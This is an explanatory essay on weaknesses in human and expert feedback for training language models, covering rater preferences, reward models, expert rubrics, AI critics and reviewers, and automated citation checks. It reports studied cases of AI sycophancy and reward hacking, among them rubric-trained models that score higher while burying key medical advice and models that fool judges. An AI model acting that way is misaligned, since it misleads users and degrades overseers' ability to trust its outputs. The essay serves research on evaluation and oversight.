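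A more basic weakness of the user trial was that it recorded what people liked at the time, as did the clicks used in training. This made it a poor way to detect that the model had become too pleasing.

User clicks also differ from hired raters' labels. Users judge answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, and choose when to click. A hired rater usually compares two answers under written instructions and isn't the person being flattered. OpenAI's account therefore doesn't show that hired raters would have taught the model the same habit. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks, since the company changed several things at once.

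### Do raters prefer to be agreed with?

A common explanation of sycophancy is that people reward it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three collections of human preferences. They used a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In an earlier check on a sample of 299 answers, the model matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

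| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement is modest in the first two collections and almost absent in the third. Much of that preference comes from cases where the user was right, so the rater was right to reward agreement.

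Results are mixed for cases where agreeing with the user is a mistake. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. High stakes increased the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena and reduced it among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers.

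This fits the idea that people who judge answers to their own questions are easier to flatter. But the three collections also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, so the raters may not explain the difference.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the claim that raters teach models to flatter is too broad. They are right about the labels, but a modest preference can still have a large effect in training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. That is close to the 60% majority for the clipped pendulum answer, though other differences between real answers would weaken the effect.

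A reward model could also learn an overly general rule from mostly correct labels. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will usually prefer responses that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues describe the result as an "agreement is good" heuristic, which the reward model could then apply to users who are wrong.

Language models that replace human raters can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scoring instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down. The team had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

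### What reward models favour

Reward models can favor features that their raters don't. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or jargon. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both answers in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. For most features, three people on Prolific judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice for each pair with the choices of four reward models.

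The reward models picked the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people picked it 33.7% of the time. For the answer with more jargon, the rates were 47.5% for the reward models and 20.9% for people. The reward models barely penalized jargon, even though the people judging these pairs clearly disliked it.

The training data may explain how this happens. In a sample of the data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. Technical terms may often come with real knowledge, and raters may have been rewarding the knowledge. A reward model that learns to reward the terms will then also reward an answer that has nothing else of value.

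On average, the reward models favored flattering answers no more than people did. Language models asked directly which answer was better picked the more flattering one about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Vagueness is the feature most relevant to expert evaluation. The questions were about research on language technology, so Bharadwaj and colleagues judged these pairs of answers themselves instead of recruiting raters on Prolific. The vague answers mentioned many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them. The reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time and differed from the experts on more than half of the pairs. No non-experts judged the same pairs, so it's unclear whether the preference for vague answers came from the reward models' raters or arose in the models themselves. The experts also knew what the study was about, which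 could have made them harder on vague answers.

Even when preference labels are correct, a model can learn style from them instead of accuracy. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) covers models that answer questions about medical images. Expert preference labels are expensive, so developers often use the reference answer as the preferred one and an answer from the model as the rejected one. Reference answers tend to be shorter and more structured. Models trained this way got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones and copied the length of the references. Their medical accuracy didn't improve, because the differences in style were easier to learn than the differences in medical content.

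### Expert labels against non-expert labels

The most direct test would be to train one copy of a model on experts' preferences and another on non-experts' preferences for the same pairs of answers, then have other experts look for errors in both models' answers. No published study appears to have done this as of 2026.

Some of the necessary data exist. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset covering 5,323 prompts in which workers with different levels of expertise gave four labels for each pair of answers. But the experiments didn't train separate models for the different groups. One experiment used agreement among all four labels to measure how strong a preference was, so it would record a weak preference if the more expert workers firmly preferred one answer and the others firmly preferred the other.

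Another experiment shows how much label quality can matter, although it didn't use preferences. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) compares two copies of the same model trained to calculate clinical scores, one rewarded for matching a benchmark's original answers and the other for matching recomputed ones. On 50 test questions that physicians had answered, the first scored 38.4% and the second 51.9%, a difference of about seven questions. The wrong labels evidently did harm, but the experiment doesn't show that non-experts would have produced them.

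Comparing expert and non-expert labels may matter more for new models than for old ones. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models often already judge better than non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality labels can still improve them. If that is right, more non-expert labels could add nothing or make a good reward model worse. But a reward model that beats non-experts on average can still choose vague answers that a specialist would reject.

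## What repairs the signal, and at what cost?

Having experts judge every answer would avoid many of these problems, but a training run can use around 100,000 scored answers, and a specialist may be able to judge only a few an hour. Some repairs therefore apply a small amount of expert work to many answers. Others leave part of the checking to programs or non-specialists.

### Spreading a few expert comments over many answers

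In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had an expert judge a small share of a model's answers. A second model, the grader, learned from these judgments and scored the rest. As training changed the answers, the expert judged new batches, and the grader learned from those judgments too.

The expert was a language model much stronger than the one being trained. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for AI alignment experiments. In both cases the grader started as a copy of the weaker model.

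Ye and Benton first trained the weaker models directly on the expert's scores, which took up to about 100,000 judgments. They counted the resulting gain as 100% and measured how much of it other methods achieved with fewer expert judgments.

| How the grader learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| From a rubric based on the expert's judgments | 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
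| By repeated fine-tuning on the expert's written judgments | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The 8% and 39% are the best results before over-optimisation set in. Ye and Benton used the expert to determine when to stop, so a developer without an expert might do worse.

The expert's comments mattered more than its scores. When the grader learned only from the scores, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps of every update. In a smaller test, a grader that learned from the comments alone did as well as one that learned from both. If an expert gives the clipped pendulum answer 60 out of 100, the score doesn't show why the answer lost 40 points. A comment such as "true only for small swings" gives the reason. Lang and Forré's method for correcting labels requires the developer to know which flaws each rater noticed, and written comments supply much of that information.

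The experiments leave open the most important question, which is whether comments can teach a weak grader to notice missing conditions in a subject it barely knows. Opus stood in for human experts, and it both taught the grader and measured the results, so "100%" means that the weaker model did as well by Opus's standards as it would have with direct training. If Opus overlooks a missing condition, the grader can learn to overlook it too, and the final score won't reveal the problem. Human experts also disagree with one another, get tired, and write less than a language model does. The experiments covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and short stories contain few facts to get wrong.

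The method would still need a lot of expert time. The version that achieved the full gain on research plans with the fewest expert judgments started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. At half an hour each, the first batch alone would take a human expert 1,500 hours. Ye and Benton also tried to get more from each judgment by picking answers on which the grader was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert. For graders that learned from examples or rubrics in their instructions, this worked no better than picking at random.

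### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric lists the criteria an answer should meet, each with a weight. A judge, now often a language model, decides which criteria the answer meets. The score is usually the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

Suppose a pharmacist's rubric for the flu question gives 3 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning that the hot drink may contain paracetamol, and 1 for each of four pieces of ordinary advice, such as resting. An answer with only the dose and the warning scores 6 out of 10.

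The rubric helps because it lists what an answer might be missing. A layperson may never wonder what the hot drink contains, but they can easily check for a warning once the rubric calls for one. The pharmacist does the difficult work of deciding what to check once, and the judge can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers to the same question.

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to train models on medical questions. Its 7,034 questions, each with a pair of answers, came from public preference datasets. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric based on the majority's choice, one physician suggested corrections, and another had to approve the result. The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours and cost about $15,000, at $24 an hour. Each rubric therefore cost just over $2 and took between five and six minutes of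 physician time, which is cheap but leaves little time to think about what might be missing.

The starting model scored 40.6 on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training with the draft rubrics raised the score to 46.9, and training with the physicians' corrected rubrics raised it to 51.0. The corrections added much less on the hardest questions, where the score rose from 5.2 to 21.2 with the drafts and to 22.9 with the corrected rubrics. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the drafts did better than the corrected rubrics (85.3 against 81.7). The comparison may understate what the physicians contributed, because even the drafts started from their choices. *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites another benchmark, RubricBench, which showed a persistent gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics.

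Once a rubric exists, applying it is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run with 402 prompts and an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria per prompt. Using a language model as the judge cost about $12 for the whole run.

### How a model can score higher and answer worse

A model can learn to score higher without giving better advice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small model with medical rubrics. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's criteria for individual questions, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that practising clinicians had written and the researchers had kept out of training.

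After training, the model wrote answers about four times as long and often buried the most important advice. When told "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

Adding up points is part of the problem. Under the pharmacist's rubric, an answer with the right dose and all four pieces of ordinary advice but no warning scores 7 out of 10, while the safer answer scores 6. The researchers found the same incentive when they edited answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the average reward by only 0.9 points, while a harmless rewording raised it by about 1. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3.

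To fix this, the researchers group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. If the dose and the warning form one group worth 6 points and the ordinary advice forms another worth 4, the answer without the warning scores 4 and the safer answer still scores 6. Each group also has a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. Training with these rubrics gave a score of 36.8 on the clinicians' criteria, better than 26.0 but still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Language models applied all the criteria, so it would be useful for clinicians to read the answers too.

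These results cast some doubt on the gains in *ClinAlign*, because HealthBench scores can rise while answers become less appropriate. But Lyu and colleagues usually stopped training within about 20 steps, compared with 300 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and their models also improved on a test of general requests.

The judge can make mistakes too. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "vacuous credit" when a judge marks a criterion as met although the answer lacks the required information. This defeats the purpose of a rubric meant to catch omissions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier project in which models fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own work. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes fixing defects in rubrics before training, and mentions another method that randomly omits some criteria at each step so the model can't tailor its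 answers to a fixed list.

None of these methods helps with an omission that the rubric's author didn't foresee. Suppose a physics rubric gives marks only for the pendulum formula and the meaning of L and g. An answer that leaves out "for small swings" still gets full marks, so training on these scores doesn't reward the model for including the condition.

### AI critics

A critic is a model that points out possible errors for a rater to consider. OpenAI tested one called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4 and trained mainly on code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to hide bugs in ChatGPT's code and then rate critiques of it. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded good.

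Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", even though most of the tasks in that data weren't about code.

CriticGPT also raised more false alarms and trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more comprehensive ones than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did. In an earlier experiment cited in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they were shown a model's critiques.

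A rater who has a critic's help no longer has to find the problem, but still has to decide whether the critic's objection is right. A layperson can check a warning about paracetamol by looking at the packet. But if a critic objects that an economic model assumes the wrong kind of market, most laypeople can't tell whether the objection matters, and a confident but mistaken objection could lead them to reject a good answer.

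### How good are AI reviewers now?

The most detailed comparison with human experts comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had 45 scientists assess 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI systems that could open a paper's files, run programs and search the web. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

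| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 did better overall than the best human reviewers, although more of its criticisms were wrong. The AI systems could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made about nine on average. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a disadvantage for AI, but it may have helped, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms can leave out the weaker ones.

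The AI reviewers often missed that a paper had already dealt with a problem. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper contained an equation for that correction. The scientists noted 37 such mistakes in their comments. A rater who knows where to look can easily refute such a claim, but one who trusts the critic may mark down an answer for leaving out something it contains.

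The most common complaint was that AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A specialist explained that the experiment's team keeps such material inside CERN, the European physics laboratory, and doesn't normally have to publish it. The AI reviewers did better at laborious checks. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's formulas with its code and found an ambiguity that none of the other reviewers noticed. The scientist who assessed this criticism was impressed and admitted that they rarely read the code because it takes so long.

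We can learn more from these results about the quality of the criticisms than about the errors that nobody mentioned. The three AI systems together raised about 59% of the human criticisms that met all three standards. Developers have replaced all three systems since the study, so newer models may do better.

### Planted errors

Researchers can measure what AI reviewers miss by inserting errors into papers and counting how many the systems find. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) inserted errors that undermined a paper's main claims. GPT-5 located only 39.1% of them, even with ten guesses per paper. By June 2026, the best system tested in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) caught 71.6% of a different set of errors. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the figures are only a rough sign of progress.

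The best system in that test reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. The summary helps it compare distant passages and notice, for example, that a symbol has changed meaning. It caught 68.4% of the errors in reasoning, compared with 36.8% for a single request to review the whole paper. In public use, people liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them. The most common complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

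*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tests AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Litvak's first errors were too easy for current models, so he also deleted information from the papers. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Every system struggled with the omissions.

Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, along with the details of their preregistration (a plan published before the study). Without these, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

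Running the same model three times didn't uncover additional errors, but combining different models did. This suggests that most of the missed errors were missed because of blind spots rather than by chance. Models from different companies have partly different blind spots, although they seem to have shared one for these seven omissions.

These models cost very little to use. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, while Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, cost about $50 and found 57 errors. Dealing with the comments is the larger burden. GPT-5.5 made 512 on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong. He used a language model to match comments with planted errors and checked only some of the matches himself. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in ordinary papers.

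### Judging which idea is better

Current models are less reliable at judging quality than at finding errors. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which researchers were confident and saw a large difference in quality. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, while another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%.

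With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Researchers' preferences also don't measure success, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the model couldn't search the web. Both the people and the model might do better with more time and information.

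This gives developers a reason not to let a model replace experts on such judgments yet. The AI judge in Hwang and colleagues' study also appeared to agree more with near-experts than with people who knew the exact topic. A model that is good at finding planted errors can still be a poor judge of which research is worth doing.

### More time, more sources and narrower questions

Giving non-experts more time and better sources seems the simplest repair, but it helps less when the rater doesn't know what to look for.

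The contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult manuals, but found fewer planted bugs than the models did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason was that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular code libraries, and then by the difficulty of the bugs.

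Longer checks are also expensive. If a comparison takes 50 minutes instead of the 10 that WebGPT's raters spent, the same budget buys a fifth as many labels. A developer can save money by reserving the longer checks for answers where an error would do serious harm.

Asking raters about each quality separately can make better use of their attention. Xi and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers judge each criterion less well when they consider several at once. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 found flaws more reliably when told to look for errors than when asked for a general review. Specific instructions seem to help experts too. NASA's scientists found more false citation details when they used a checklist.

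A non-expert can answer "Does this source support the sentence?" much better than "Is the answer missing an important condition?" They may only guess at the second question, and recording the guess under a specific label in the dataset would make it look more precise than it is. Developers also have to train on the separate judgments, which WebGPT's researchers didn't do.

Discussion can also improve expert labels. In *TASTE*, researchers scored proposals alone, discussed them in pairs, and then revised their scores. Agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% for the revised judgments in which they were most confident. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between people from different pairs, so the rise can't come from partners giving in to each other. Some of it may come from leaving out the less confident judgments. A developer who leaves out such judgments gets cleaner labels but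 learns less about the difficult cases.

### Sending each answer to someone who knows the subject

In *ClinAlign*, a physician chose the same answer as the user who had originally rated the pair in 60% to 64% of cases. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. The difference of 6 to 10 percentage points is modest, but it suggests that the physicians shared some standards that the users didn't. The users may also have known things about their own needs that the physicians couldn't see.

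Assigning experts to questions they know about can matter more than hiring more experts. In the pendulum example, the preference flipped when people who knew physics provided a fifth of the labels, and experts who didn't know physics did not count towards that fifth.

Raters can't be relied on to turn down tasks they lack the knowledge to judge. OpenAI's contractors could decline code reviews but turned down only 4% of tasks, typically because the task was broken or not in English. Another person or a model therefore has to decide which knowledge an answer requires. Lyu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to separate medical questions from others, but finding the right specialist within medicine is harder. Any doctor or nurse might seem qualified to judge advice about flu, but a pharmacist may be the most likely to think of the ingredients in a hot drink.

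Matching experts closely to the material is slow and limits what a developer can cover. Kim and colleagues used only papers for which they could find a scientist in the right subfield. The 45 scientists worked for 469 hours, or about seven minutes per judgment, counting two judgments for each of the 908 criticisms that two scientists assessed. Even these well-matched experts agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but on how important it was only 59.9% of the time.

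Pay varies widely too. *ClinAlign*'s 632 hours would have cost about $107,000 at the $170 an hour that one company offered a physicist in 2026. It makes sense to reserve experts for answers that need their knowledge, and to use programs to check the references first.

### Automatic checks of citations and results

A program can look up every reference in a database, test whether its link works, and compare its title and authors with the official record. It can also run code or repeat a calculation. These checks cost almost nothing per answer, and a program can check all 40 citations in an answer that a rater has only ten minutes to review.

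Automated checks are most useful when the question has a clear answer. A lookup can catch many invented references, though İlter found that gaps in databases and badly extracted text can make real ones look false. It can't tell whether a real paper supports the claim, and in Jeong's biomedical test, real papers that didn't support the claim were far more common than invented ones. To check for support, a program has to retrieve the source and have a language model compare it with the sentence, which is less reliable than a lookup.

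Tests of results can detect only the errors they cover. Wen and colleagues trained a model with a reward based on two easy tests, and it learned to write programs that people wrongly accepted. Correct results can also come with overly broad claims, as Nguyen and Bagci's auditors found in papers written by AI agents.

A check also changes what the model learns. If a developer rewards every working link, the model can raise its score by adding real but irrelevant references. It is safer to reject answers with invented references and give no extra points for the number of citations. Even then, somebody has to sample the citations that pass and read the sources.

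### Which repair suits which error?

| Error | Most useful repair | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Automatic lookup | Database gaps cause false alarms |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | A rater or model with the full text | The reader may not notice that the source supports only a weaker claim |
| Wrong calculation or faulty program | Repeating the calculation or running thorough tests | The conclusion may be too broad even if the result is correct |
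| Contradiction between distant passages | An AI critic that keeps a running summary | Raters have to sort out false alarms |
| Missing condition that an expert can predict | An expert rubric that requires it | Points for easy criteria can outweigh it |
| Missing condition that nobody predicted | An expert on the subject who comments on the actual answer | Experts are scarce and miss things too |

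The table lists the repairs from cheapest to most expensive, so it makes sense for a developer to start at the top and reserve experts for catching missing conditions. A grader model could then apply the experts' comments to other answers, but so far the evidence for that step comes from a model standing in for the expert.

When training removes only the errors that are easier to catch, an answer with a missing condition looks more trustworthy than before. An invented reference or an obvious contradiction would have made the reader more careful with the rest of the answer. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when their model stopped contradicting itself but still gave wrong answers.

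Developers therefore need to keep some expert judgments out of training and use them only for testing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the usual rubric score improved steadily, and the researchers saw the damage only when they applied the clinicians' criteria they had held back.
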